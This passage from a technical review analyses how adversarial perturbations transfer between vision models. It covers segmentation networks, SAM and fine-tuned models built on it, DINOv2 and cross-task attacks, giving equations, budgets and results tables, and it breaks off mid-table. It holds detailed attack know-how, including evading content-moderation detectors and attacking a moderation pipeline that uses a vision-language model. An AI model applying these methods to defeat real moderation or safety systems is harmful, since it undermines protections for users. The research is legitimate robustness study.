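Transfer depended on the number of attack steps. With classifiers, extra steps improve transfer at first and then reduce it, because the perturbation starts *overfitting* to the surrogate, exploiting quirks that other networks don't share. Attacks on PSPNet with a ResNet encoder, which has shortcut connections around its layers, overfit after about five steps, while attacks on FCN8s, whose VGG encoder has no such shortcuts, did not overfit even after 10,000 steps.

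Transfer from FCN8s was still limited, which Gu and colleagues attribute to scale. Segmentation networks recognise objects at several sizes, and each network does so in its own way. A perturbation can even fail on the network it was made on if the image changes size. Perturbations made on PSPNet at full size reduced its mIoU to 2.2%, but when the same network segmented the attacked images at half size, it scored 64.0%.

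Their remedy, *dynamic scaling*, resizes the image and its correct label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step, for 1,000 steps. The half-size score then fell to 21.9%. Dynamic scaling also improved transfer to other networks, as these mIoU values on VOC show:

| Surrogate | Target | No attack | Fixed size | Random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8s | PSPNet, ResNet50 | 78.6% | 29.8% | 12.2% |
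| FCN8s | DeepLabV3, ResNet101 | 80.6% | 41.2% | 23.7% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | FCN8s | 69.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet101 | 80.6% | 39.0% | 18.6% |
| PSPNet, ResNet50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet50 | 78.2% | 6.6% | 2.6% |

Attacks with random sizes did more damage than fixed-size attacks in every case, even though the fixed-size attacks used a step count chosen for its results on the target models. A real attacker could not see those results.

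When PSPNet and DeepLabV3 used the same type of encoder, even the fixed-size attack transferred almost completely. Developers usually start such networks from downloaded encoder weights, so these two may have started from the same weights. If so, the result reflects that shared origin more than transfer between independent models.

### Hiding the context from the surrogate

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, attribute poor transfer to the models' use of context. A network can use a rider to recognise the motorcycle underneath, even if the perturbation has damaged the motorcycle's own features. Their attack therefore computes the perturbation on the surrogate with most of the image hidden.

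It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a small patch at a random place in each and blacks out everything else. The patches measure 32 by 32 pixels, so in a picture of 512 by 512 they would cover about 6% of the area. If $m_j$ is a mask with 1 inside the patches and 0 outside, the attack raises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(f((x+\delta)\odot m_j),\,y\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, $y$ is the correct label map and $L$ is cross-entropy. Each of the ten steps uses five new masks. Because the surrogate sees so little of the scene, the perturbation has to do its damage inside each patch, without relying on what the surrogate makes of the rest.

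On VOC, with a budget of 8/255, perturbations made on an FCN with a ResNet50 encoder reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet101 encoder from 75.6% to 13.0%. PGD reduced it to 37.7%, and EBAD, which attacks several surrogates at once, to 25.7%.

Part of that lead comes from SegTrans using more of the perturbation budget. The image-quality scores that Song and colleagues report imply a root-mean-square change of about 7.5 brightness levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD and EBAD. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, is a fairer comparison because its change is about 6.2 levels. It left the same target at 24.5% mIoU. Across twelve combinations of surrogate, target and dataset, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 3 to 17 points more than MI-FGSM did.

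Song and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate has little effect. Their own results support this for the segmentation design but not for the encoder. These are the mIoU values of the same DeepLabV3+ target, which has a ResNet101 encoder, under perturbations from twelve surrogates:

| Surrogate's design | MobileNet encoder | ResNet50 encoder | ResNet101 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
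| PSPNet | 41.9% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepLabV1 | 37.6% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 50.7% | 16.8% | 5.1% |

A DeepLabV3+ with the small MobileNet encoder was the worst surrogate, although it shares the target's design. An FCN with a ResNet101 encoder was a better surrogate than the target itself. So if an attacker can learn only one thing about a segmentation model, it should probably be the encoder. However, FSPGD transferred well even between networks with different encoders.

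### From one promptable model to another

SAM comes in three sizes, SAM-B, SAM-L and SAM-H, which have separate weights but the same general design and training data. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* made perturbations on SAM-B and tested them on the other two and on FastSAM, a promptable model that has a different architecture and was trained on 2% of SA-1B.

This study found that pushing features away from their clean values barely changed another model's features, while steering them towards a second photograph's features did. It attributes the difference to SAM's task. A classifier's features are organised by category, so features that move away from "dog" tend to approach some other category. SAM does not learn categories, so moving away from the clean features may have no more effect on another model than random noise. The features of a natural image provide a direction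 that is also meaningful in other models. UAD's warped target keeps natural textures and object parts, which should help transfer in the same way.

The ranking of the attacks on 1,000 SA-1B images fits this explanation. The table gives mIoU at 8/255:

| Attack computed on SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H | FastSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM with many source clicks | 77.1% | 78.7% | 38.1% |
| Pushing features away (TAP) | 75.1% | 77.4% | 37.7% |
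| Pulling towards another photograph | 70.8% | 73.1% | 32.7% |
| Pulling towards a warped copy (UAD) | 66.1% | 69.0% | 28.8% |

The attacks changed the masks much less than the features. Pulling the features towards those of a photograph instead of pushing them away gained only four or five points, and about 77% of SAM-H's masks kept an IoU of at least 50% even under UAD. FastSAM scored low under every attack, but the comparison doesn't include its score on clean images, so it is unclear how much of this the attacks caused.

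A larger surrogate improved transfer a little. Perturbations made on SAM-H left SAM-L with an mIoU of 63.9% and SAM-B with 61.1%. SAM-B's mIoU was lower than the 63.3% on SAM-H itself. Attacking SAM-B and SAM-L together hardly improved transfer to SAM-H, leaving its mIoU at 68.4%, compared with 69.0% from attacking SAM-B alone.

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* measured much stronger transfer among the same three models. A momentum attack on SAM-B's embedding left SAM-H with an mIoU of 35.0%. This test used a budget of 10/255 and SAM's automatic mode, whose filters can discard a damaged mask, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The paper's own attack, UMI-GRAT, left SAM-H with an mIoU of 15.4%. But UMI-GRAT starts from a perturbation that its developers computed on SAM-H's encoder, so if they used the same starting perturbation here, SAM-H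 was not an unseen model.

*Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* reports that UAD did not transfer to SEEM, the promptable model outside the SAM family that also labels categories. Croce and Hein fooled SEEM by attacking its own encoder, so it is not especially robust. The UAD paper attributes the failed transfer to SEEM's training on COCO photographs with category labels, which it says gives SEEM's features information that SAM's lack. It suggests adding a loss term aimed at category features, but does not test one.

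### Attacking a fine-tuned model through the public encoder

Developers who adapt SAM to a new field usually *fine-tune* its image encoder (train it further on their own data) and train a new decoder from scratch. UMI-GRAT attacks the resulting model. The attacker has the public SAM and the image to be perturbed, but not the developer's data, decoder or modified encoder. The attacker runs an offline stage once, then a short stage for each image.

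The offline stage produces a shared starting perturbation, the *universal meta-initialisation* (UMI). It has two aims. The perturbation should already disturb the encoder on most images, and a few further steps on a new image should make it much stronger. For each of 20,000 photographs, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, the method takes the current perturbation $\delta$ and computes one updated version for each aim, $\tilde\delta_1$ and $\tilde\delta_2$. It then sets

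$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\tfrac12\big[(\tilde\delta_1-\delta)+(\tilde\delta_2-\delta)\big]$$

which is simply the average of the two. If one aim moves a colour value's change from 2 to 6 and the other moves it from 2 to 4, the new change is 5. The method goes through the photographs seven times. The hope is that a pattern that works on so many images exploits something basic in the encoder, which fine-tuning is unlikely to remove.

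For each new image, the attack first takes one step that brings the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs. This matters for images such as CT scans, which look very different from SAM's training data. The attack then takes ten ordinary steps, using a loss that accounts for the unknown changes to the encoder.

The need for such a loss comes from the chain rule. If $f_i$ is the $i$-th block of SAM's encoder and $h_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made to it, the attacker's gradient contains the first of these products, but the fine-tuned model's gradient contains the second:

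$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\prod_{i=1}^{m}\big(\nabla f_i+\nabla h_i\big)$$

Suppose the public encoder has two blocks that multiply a small change by 2 and by 3, so its gradient is 6. If fine-tuning changes the 3 to −1, the fine-tuned model's gradient is −2. The attacker raises the pixel value because the public model's gradient is positive, but this lowers the fine-tuned model's loss.

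The attacker doesn't know $h_i$, so UMI-GRAT replaces it with random noise in proportion to SAM's own gradient. After some simplification, this gives the *gradient robust* loss, which the attack raises:

$$L_{\text{GR}}=\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the perturbed and clean outputs of block $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. Because of the noise, the perturbation has to work for many slightly different versions of the encoder. The noise is only a guess at the effect of fine-tuning, which changes a network systematically.

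### What UMI-GRAT did to three kinds of model

The study attacked three models built on SAM, with a budget of 10/255. The first outlines organs in abdominal CT scans from the Synapse dataset. It is built on SAM-B, and its developers tuned the encoder with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. The other two use SAM-H with *adapters*, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network. One finds shadows in the ISTD dataset, and the other finds camouflaged objects in COD10K, CAMO and CHAMELEON.

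Each field has its own measure. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas, so it is somewhat more lenient than IoU. The balanced error rate averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so guessing would give 50%. The structure score compares the shapes of the predicted and correct masks and has a maximum of 1.

| Data | Measure | No attack | Momentum attack | UMI-GRAT |
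|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | Dice (higher is better) | 81.9% | 40.8% | 5.2% |
| ISTD | Balanced error (lower is better) | 1.4% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| COD10K | Structure (higher is better) | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| CAMO | Structure | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.329 |
| CHAMELEON | Structure | 0.896 | 0.352 | 0.332 |

UMI-GRAT ruined the medical model's segmentations. It caused the shadow model to make about nine times as many errors, though the model still classified most pixels correctly. On camouflaged objects, the ordinary momentum attack on SAM's embedding was nearly as damaging as UMI-GRAT.

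When the two stages were tested separately, which one helped more depended on the target. The momentum attack alone left the medical model's Dice score at 40.8%. Adding only the shared start lowered it to 37.5%, while adding only the new loss lowered it to 6.3%. On COD10K, the shared start helped slightly more than the loss. The paper's interpretation is that the start is most useful when the fine-tuned model remains close to SAM, and the loss when the model has changed more. The start may also have had little effect on CT scans because it came from SAM-H's encoder, whereas the medical model uses SAM-B's.

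Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, which looks for perturbations that still do damage when changed slightly, raised the shadow model's error to 34.0%. On the CT scans, the combination left a Dice score of 9.6% and was weaker than UMI-GRAT alone.

### Searching for a region instead of a point

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents VeSCA, an attack that looks for a region of adversarial images that all strongly change SAM's embedding, then picks one at random. It searches for a region because an image that fools SAM only by a narrow margin may stop working once fine-tuning has shifted the encoder slightly.

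The region consists of several *simplexes*. A simplex contains all the weighted averages of its corner points, so three corners give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. Here each corner is a perturbed image. If the corners stay within the perturbation budget, their averages do too. VeSCA builds four simplexes of four corners each:

1. Ten momentum steps produce the first corner. They move the image's embedding away from its clean value and towards the average embedding of 40 photographs from SA-1B.
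2. To get starting points for the other simplexes, the attack cuts this image into patches, rotates them and rearranges them.
3. It adds the remaining corners one at a time, starting each from the centre of the existing ones.

For a simplex $S$ with volume $V(S)$, the third step raises

$$\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} D\big(\phi(x'_h),\phi(x)\big)+\lambda\log V(S)$$

where $x'_1,\dots,x'_H$ are random images from the simplex, $D$ is the distance between embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the volume. Without the volume term, the corners could all collapse onto one strong adversarial image. (The attack adds this term from the third corner onwards, since two points enclose no area.)

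Qin and colleagues used the same adapter-tuned shadow and camouflage models, and added two others. SAM-Road traces roads in satellite pictures from the CityScale dataset. Grounded SAM segments objects named in a text, here from the SegInW collection, by passing boxes from a separate detector to SAM. At 10/255, VeSCA and the strongest earlier attack on each dataset gave these results:

| Model and data | Measure | No attack | Best earlier attack | VeSCA |
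|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, ISTD | Balanced error | 1.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Camouflage model, CAMO | Structure | 0.847 | 0.331 | 0.316 |
| Camouflage model, CHAMELEON | Structure | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| SAM-Road, CityScale | Share of roads found | 67.9% | 23.0% | 20.0% |
| Grounded SAM, SegInW | Average precision | 51.3% | 32.3% | 28.9% |

The paper's headline improvement of 12.7% comes from SAM-Road alone. UMI-GRAT lowered SAM-Road's recall by 45 percentage points, to 22.96%, and VeSCA lowered it by 48, to 20.05%. The difference is about three points, or 12.7% in relative terms. On the camouflage data, the relative gains were below 5%.

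Most of VeSCA's strength on shadows also comes from the pull towards the average SA-1B embedding rather than the geometry of its region. The shadow model's error was 13.2% under the full attack, 11.5% without the rearranged patches, and only 6.3% without the pull. BSR, an earlier attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reached 5.0% alone and 6.0% when the region used the same shuffling. The region thus added about one point in that comparison, while the pull, which uses 40 ordinary photographs, added about seven. As in *Unsegment Anything*, giving the features a natural target seems to matter a great deal for transfer.

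### How much fine-tuning removes

Qin and colleagues describe SAM as a single point of failure for the systems built on it. Their experiments and those with UMI-GRAT support a weaker claim. Perturbations computed on the public encoder damaged every fine-tuned model in the two studies, but the damage ranged from near-total failure on CT scans to an error rate of about 13% on shadows.

The medical, shadow and camouflage models all had newly trained decoders, but these gave little protection against attacks on the encoder's output, which do not depend on SAM's original decoder. Attack-SAM, which does depend on the original decoder, transferred poorly. It left 47.1% of the roads detectable on SAM-Road, compared with 34.1% for a momentum attack on the embedding, and raised the shadow model's error to only 1.4%.

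For the encoder, a simple inequality shows when the weakness has to survive. Let $\phi$ be SAM's encoder, $\phi_\tau$ the fine-tuned one, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the perturbed image. Then

$$\|\phi_\tau(x')-\phi_\tau(x)\|\ge\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|-\|\phi_\tau(x')-\phi(x')\|-\|\phi_\tau(x)-\phi(x)\|$$

If the attack moves SAM's embedding by 10 and fine-tuning has moved each image's embedding by 3, the attack still moves the fine-tuned embedding by at least 4. If fine-tuning has moved each by 5 or more, the inequality no longer guarantees that the attack moves the embedding at all. The guarantee depends on how far training has changed the output on these images, not on how many layers or weights the developer trained. A large change to one early layer could matter more than tiny changes to all of them.

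The shadow and camouflage models both use adapters on SAM-H. The UMI-GRAT experiments measured how far the momentum attack moved the embeddings of SAM and of each fine-tuned model. The two distances were nearly equal for camouflaged objects, which appear in ordinary photographs, but for shadows the fine-tuned model's embedding moved much less than SAM's. The same tuning method on the same encoder therefore preserved the weakness in one task and reduced it in the other. On CT scans, the fine-tuned model's embedding also moved much less under the momentum attack, but using UMI-GRAT's loss restored most of the movement.

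Under VeSCA, models with more tuning surprisingly kept less of their clean scores. Grounded SAM, which uses SAM's original encoder, kept 56%. The camouflage model, which has adapters, kept 37% on CAMO, and SAM-Road, whose developers retrained the whole encoder, kept 30%. This doesn't show that more tuning makes a model more vulnerable, because the three models do different jobs and are scored with different measures. Grounded SAM also uses boxes, which make SAM's masks harder to destroy.

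Answering the question requires varying the amount of tuning on one task, which neither study did. A suitable test would train several models on the same CT scans: one with only a new decoder, one with LoRA, one with the early encoder blocks retrained and one with all of them retrained. It would then give them the same perturbed images. It should also include random noise of the same strength, which is missing from both studies' main comparisons. A specialised model may tolerate noise less well than SAM, so some of the reported damage may be unrelated to inheritance.

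Work on classifiers suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably protect a model from attacks on its encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes attacks on public encoders that still work after developers have tuned the encoders for a new task. In one example it cites, a classifier was right on 82.0% of clean images and 35.6% of attacked ones. Fine-tuning it on adversarial examples raised its accuracy on attacked images to 62.3% but lowered its accuracy on clean images to 68.7%.

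## Transfer between classification and segmentation

In some published results, adversarial images that fool a classifier also fool a segmentation model, while in others they do not. Whether the two models share an encoder explains much of this disagreement.

*Separate networks* share no weights, as when a website runs its own image classifier and also offers SAM for cutting out objects. With a *shared encoder*, one network turns the image into features and two small heads use them, one to classify the image and the other to label its pixels. An attack that corrupts the features affects both heads, so transfer between the tasks is much less surprising than between separate networks. Such transfer is weak evidence that separately trained classifiers and segmentation models have anything in common.

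### From a classifier to a separate segmentation model

Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images on a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then tested SAM on them with many different clicks. SAM lost several masks and kept many others. They call this a partial success and attribute it to the difference between the two tasks, but they show only a picture, with no score and no comparison with random noise. Noise alone degrades SAM's masks somewhat (in Han and colleagues' tests, a strength of 10/255 reduced mIoU to 87%), so the few missing masks may have little to do with the classifier.

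An earlier study, Gurbaxani and Mishra's *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), found no effect. They attacked three ImageNet classifiers and ran the attacked images through Mask R-CNN, which finds the objects in a picture and draws a mask for each. In their examples, the masks for the clean and attacked images look the same.

One explanation for why attacks on classifiers fail against Mask R-CNN is that cropping and rescaling destroy them. In one test, an attack made a classifier label a dog as a tennis ball with 76% confidence. Cutting one row of pixels from the image lowered the confidence to 50%, and cutting two columns as well made the classifier recognise a golden retriever again. Rotating the image by one degree also undid the attack. Mask R-CNN examines objects at many sizes and positions, so on this explanation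 such a fragile pattern cannot survive in it.

I doubt that cropping explains the failure on Mask R-CNN, which runs its encoder on the whole image and crops the resulting features, not the pixels. Rescaling the image on input is a more plausible cause. The more serious problem is that these adversarial images hardly transferred to any model. The tennis ball image made on a ResNet50 classifier failed on VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. An attack that doesn't transfer between classifiers was unlikely to transfer to a segmentation model, so we can't tell from its failure there whether the change of task makes transfer harder.

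The attacks were also poorly suited to transfer. Two of the three, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that alters the attacked model's label. An image that only just crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another network's, which lies in a different place.

### Flattening the features

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, got much better transfer by ignoring the classifier's output. Their motivating example was content moderation, where a service may run several detectors on each upload, such as one for explicit pictures and another for text. An attacker trying to evade them all doesn't know which tasks they perform, so a loss written for one task is a poor fit.

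Their attack is based on an analogy with contrast. If we lower the contrast of a photograph far enough, nobody can make out the objects in it. Dispersion reduction does the same to a map of features inside the network. If $F_k(x)$ is the feature map at layer $k$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\operatorname{Std}\big(F_k(x+\delta)\big)$$

where Std is the standard deviation of the numbers in the map. The attacker needs a public classifier but no label, and never queries the target.

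To explain why this should work on any task, Lu and colleagues consider a later unit that computes a weighted sum $y=w\cdot a$ of the features $a$. A small step of size $\alpha$ that lowers the standard deviation changes the unit's output by about

$$\Delta y=-\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,a)}{\operatorname{Std}(a)}$$

(Their version has a different constant in front.) A unit that responds strongly to the clean image usually has large weights where the features are large. Their covariance is then positive, so the output falls.

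If four features have values 9, 1, 1 and 1, a unit that detects the first outputs 9 and a unit that detects the second outputs 1. If an attack could flatten the features completely, all four would become 3 and both units would output 3. Their outputs would no longer show the next layer which feature was present. The attack removes the differences between the features but doesn't lower every value, since the second unit's output rises from 1 to 3.

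If every location had identical features, a segmentation head that scores each location in the same way would give every pixel the same score, and the mask would cover either the whole image or none of it. Real attacks don't make the features nearly this uniform.

Lu and colleagues used an attack called dispersion reduction to compute perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They tested the perturbations on five object detectors and on the segmentation networks DeepLabV3+, DeepLabV3 and FCN. Dispersion reduction left mIoU 31% lower and the detection score 52% lower, in relative terms, than the best of four rival attacks. It also degraded four commercial services from Google Cloud Vision, including its text detector.

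The rival attacks transferred to some extent, and they did better with more and larger steps. When the researchers replaced PGD's 20 steps of one brightness level with 100 steps of four levels, the score of the detector YOLOv3 on VOC photographs dropped from 54.8 to 38.7. They saw no sign of the overfitting that limits long attacks between classifiers. Classification attacks may therefore have a reputation for failing on other tasks partly because they were run too briefly. Short runs can't fully explain the failures, though, because in the detection tests 20 steps of dispersion reduction did more damage than 500 steps of any rival.

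The choice of layer made a large difference, and attacking the middle layers of the classifier VGG16 hurt the other models most. The budget limits how far an attack can flatten the earliest layers, and the last layers vary so little on a clean image that there isn't much variation to remove. The standard deviation also fell furthest in the middle layers, so an attacker can use this drop to choose a layer without access to the target.

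Lu and colleagues suspect that the attack transfers because networks for different tasks extract similar simple features in their early layers. That seems plausible, but the target networks' encoders may have been pretrained as ImageNet classifiers, in which case the source and target networks shared much of their training.

### From SAM's encoder outwards

There is less evidence on transfer in the other direction. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. It builds a moderation system from SAM and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. SAM proposes masks for the objects in an uploaded picture. The system then blacks out one region at a time and uses Qwen to judge whether what remains is harmful. If blacking out a syringe changes the result, the syringe was probably part of what made the picture harmful. The system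 outputs a map of the harmful regions.

Hang and colleagues used an attack similar to Croce and Hein's, pushing SAM's embedding away from its clean value on 100 images with a budget of 8/255. The share of harmful objects that SAM separated cleanly fell by 49%. The system's precision, the share of flagged regions that were actually harmful, fell by only 9%, and its recall, the share of harmful objects it found, rose by 3%. Hang and colleagues concluded that the noise made for SAM does not affect the vision-language model.

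Precision depends on SAM's masks as well as on Qwen's answers, so the 9% does not measure how much damage reached Qwen. The system counts an object as found once the flagged region covers half of it, so masks that run into the background can easily cover both more objects and more pixels that should not be flagged. This would raise recall and lower precision even if Qwen's answers had not changed.

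Qwen also received only resized copies of the attacked image with regions blacked out, and Hang and colleagues think these steps destroy the perturbation. Their attack in the opposite direction has the same problem. They perturbed images so that Qwen's encoder would produce the features of a blank white picture, and the whole system worked about as well as before, with SAM's masks slightly better. The system therefore looks hard to fool with noise made for one component, but the experiment doesn't measure transfer between the two encoders, because the resizing may have disabled the attack even against Qwen.

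A clean test would reverse Zhang and colleagues' experiment by crafting perturbations against SAM's encoder and giving the perturbed images, without further changes, to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Nobody seems to have published such a test, though it would take little compute. It would need random noise of the same strength for comparison, and a classifier built on SAM's own encoder to confirm that the perturbations still work at the classifier's image size.

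### One encoder with two heads

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) measured attack transfer between tasks that share an encoder in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels and that developers use for many tasks. They kept the encoder fixed and trained two heads on VOC, one for classification and one for segmentation.

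Like many vision transformers, DINOv2 outputs a feature vector for each patch of the image (a *patch token*) and one extra vector that summarises the whole image (the *class token*). Pulfer and colleagues compared attacks on each head's output with attacks that ignore both heads and turn the tokens away from the directions they have for the clean image. Before measuring the angle, they subtracted the average token over a set of images, because a large component common to all images could otherwise hide the change.

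They limited each pixel value's change to 8/255 and also fixed the average strength at a level that works out at about 2.6 brightness levels (root mean square), so these are fairly gentle attacks. The results for the smallest DINOv2 encoder were:

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| The classification head's output | 0.0% | 19.8% |
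| The segmentation head's output | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| The class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| The patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Both kinds of token | 2.0% | 13.3% |

The attack on each head hurt that head the most, but every attack also seriously damaged performance on the other task. Transfer was stronger from classification to segmentation than in the other direction. The classification attack caused 85% of the mIoU loss that the segmentation attack did, while the segmentation attack caused only 58% of the possible loss in accuracy. A larger DINOv2 encoder gave nearly the same results.

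An attacker who knows neither task can attack the patch tokens with very little loss of effectiveness. On the larger encoder, this attack reduced mIoU to 7.5%, slightly lower than the 8.9% from attacking the segmentation head.

Disturbing the class token, which describes the whole image, ruins the segmentation map, perhaps partly because of the segmentation head's design. In their experiments across different encoders, Pulfer and colleagues attached a copy of the class token to every patch token before passing them to the segmentation head. If they did the same here, the class token was a direct input to every pixel's label. SAM's decoder doesn't work this way, so I would not assume this result applies to SAM.

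### Wrong names and wrong outlines

An mIoU as low as 19.8% is possible even with intact outlines, because VOC segmentation also evaluates class labels. If an attack left every outline perfect but changed every object's label, for example from bus to train, the background would still have an IoU of 100%, but each of the 20 object classes would have 0%, and the mean over all 21 classes would be under 5%.

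Pulfer and colleagues' example pictures suggest that something like this happened. They show six photographs with these predicted classes:

| No attack | Attack on classification | Attack on segmentation | Attack on patch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Train | Bus | Bottle |
| Bird | Aeroplane | Bird | Dog |
| Person | Cat | Bottle | Bottle |
| Sofa | Chair | TV monitor | Motorbike |
| Horse | Cow | Horse | Cat |
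| Train | Bus | Person | Bottle |

Under the classification attack, the segmentation head produced nearly the same outlines as before for the bus, the sofa, the horse and the train, but gave them a different class. The person's mask hardly changed in outline or class. The segmentation attack left the image's label correct in three of six cases.

The classification attack mostly changed the predicted label to a similar class, because its loss lowers the score of the correct class relative to its closest rival. For a bus, that rival is a train, and moving the features from "bus" to "train" may not require any change to the object's boundary. An attack on the patch tokens doesn't favor similar classes, and it produced labels less related to the correct one.

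This distinction is crucial for SAM because its masks have no class labels. An attack that changed "bus" to "train" but left the outline intact would count as a near-total success on VOC and have no effect on SAM. Zhang and colleagues' partial result is consistent with this account, but six images are weak evidence. A simple measurement that is still missing would ignore the classes and test how much object-versus-background IoU remains after a classification attack.

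The label often survives an attack on segmentation, possibly because many classifiers average evidence over patches. Suppose an image has ten patches, and a segmentation attack makes eight of them wrong, each in favour of a different class. In each of those eight, the wrong class scores 3 and the correct class scores 2. In the other two, the correct class scores 4. All other scores are zero. The correct class then averages 2.4 over the image and each wrong class averages 0.3, so the classification is still right by a wide margin, although the segmentation is wrong on 80% of the image. An attack on classification would have to make the wrong patches favour the same class.

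### Which layer to attack

Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the tokens at each of the encoder's 12 layers. These are the results for some of them:

| Layer | Class token: accuracy | Class token: mIoU | Patch tokens: accuracy | Patch tokens: mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 51.5% | 49.9% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.5% | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| 6 | 91.1% | 63.9% | 60.7% | 42.6% |
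| 9 | 38.5% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| 12 | 7.5% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 11.5% |

(The last row differs slightly from the earlier table, presumably because it comes from a separate run.)

The last layer was the best target for both tasks, as expected, because both heads take their input from it. Pulfer and colleagues don't explain why the middle layers were among the worst. Lu and colleagues found the opposite, but their targets had different encoders. The same contrast appeared within a single study in FSPGD, where attacking a late layer worked best on the source network but transferred poorly. An attacker who knows which public encoder the target uses should probably attack its final output, while one who has to guess the encoder should attack an earlier layer.

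Attacking the class token at the last layer reduced its cosine similarity with its clean direction to −0.8 and left an accuracy of 7.5%. Attacking the patch tokens turned the class token much less, to a cosine of −0.3, yet left an accuracy of 0.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the class token alone determines the label. Either the classification head also uses the patch tokens, or the direction in which the class token turns matters more than how far it turns.

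### Attention, segmentation and depth

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, asked whether different tasks are sensitive to damage in different parts of the encoder. They compared an attack that moves the embedding away from its clean value with one that changes the attention weights in the last layer. If $A_{h,r,c}$ is the weight that location $r$ gives to location $c$ in attention head $h$ on the clean image, and $A'_{h,r,c}$ is the same weight on the perturbed image, the attention attack lowers

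$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_h\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{r,c}A_{h,r,c}\,A'_{h,r,c}$$

where $N$ is the number of image patches. Suppose a patch on a bicycle wheel takes 80% of its information from the rest of the bicycle and 20% from the road. If nothing changes, its contribution is $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If the perturbation swaps the two weights, the contribution falls to $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. The weights in each row must add up to 1, so whatever the attack takes from the bicycle has to go somewhere else.

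Neither attack uses a label or a head. Silva and colleagues applied them to DINOv2 with heads for two dense prediction tasks, segmentation on ADE20K and depth estimation on indoor photographs from the NYU-Depth dataset. The depth error is the root mean square error in metres, and the budget was 8/255:

| Task and encoder | No attack | Attention | Embedding | Both | Attack on the task's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
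| Segmentation, small encoder | 42.0% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Segmentation, larger encoder | 45.0% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Depth error, small encoder | 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.46 | 2.60 |
| Depth error, larger encoder | 0.46 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 2.74 |

An attacker who didn't know the task did as well on segmentation as one who did, but caused only about half the error on depth estimation. This difference may be partly due to the metrics. An mIoU of 1% can barely fall further, whereas an attack that directly optimises depth error can keep increasing it.

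Silva and colleagues conclude that attention matters more for tasks that depend on spatial relations, and the embedding more for tasks that depend on an image's overall meaning. On classification, the embedding attack did succeed more often, on 97.9% of images compared with 86.4% for the attention attack. But that test used different encoders, trained to classify, and a budget of 2/255. When they raised the budget to 8/255 and attacked CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, accuracy fell to 1.0% under the attention attack and 0.1% under the embedding attack, which is practically the same.

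The evidence that attacking attention works better in dense tasks comes mainly from depth estimation with the larger encoder and from image captioning, where attacking attention cut the score from 1.29 to 0.08 and attacking the embedding cut it to 0.19. I believe the direction of the effect, but its size is unclear because the experiments don't compare all the tasks using the same encoder and attack budget.

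Attacks on a shared encoder have disrupted a fairly wide range of tasks. At the same low attack strength as before, Pulfer and colleagues reduced DINOv2's average precision at finding matching photographs of buildings from 82.1% to 0.6% on the easiest set. Attacking only the image encoder of the vision-language model PaliGemma reduced its accuracy from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 76.9% to 41.6% on harder questions. They also attacked the patch tokens of SAM's largest encoder, which made SAM's masks fail for both click and box prompts, though the paper shows this only in pictures.

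### Changing the encoder or changing the task

The supplement to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* contains results for 18 encoders, each in turn as source and target. Combined with the earlier table, they allow a rough comparison of two obstacles. Here the perturbations come from an attack on the classification head of the larger DINOv2 encoder:

| Target | No attack | Attacked |
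|---|---|---|
| Same encoder, classification | 97.0% | 0.0% |
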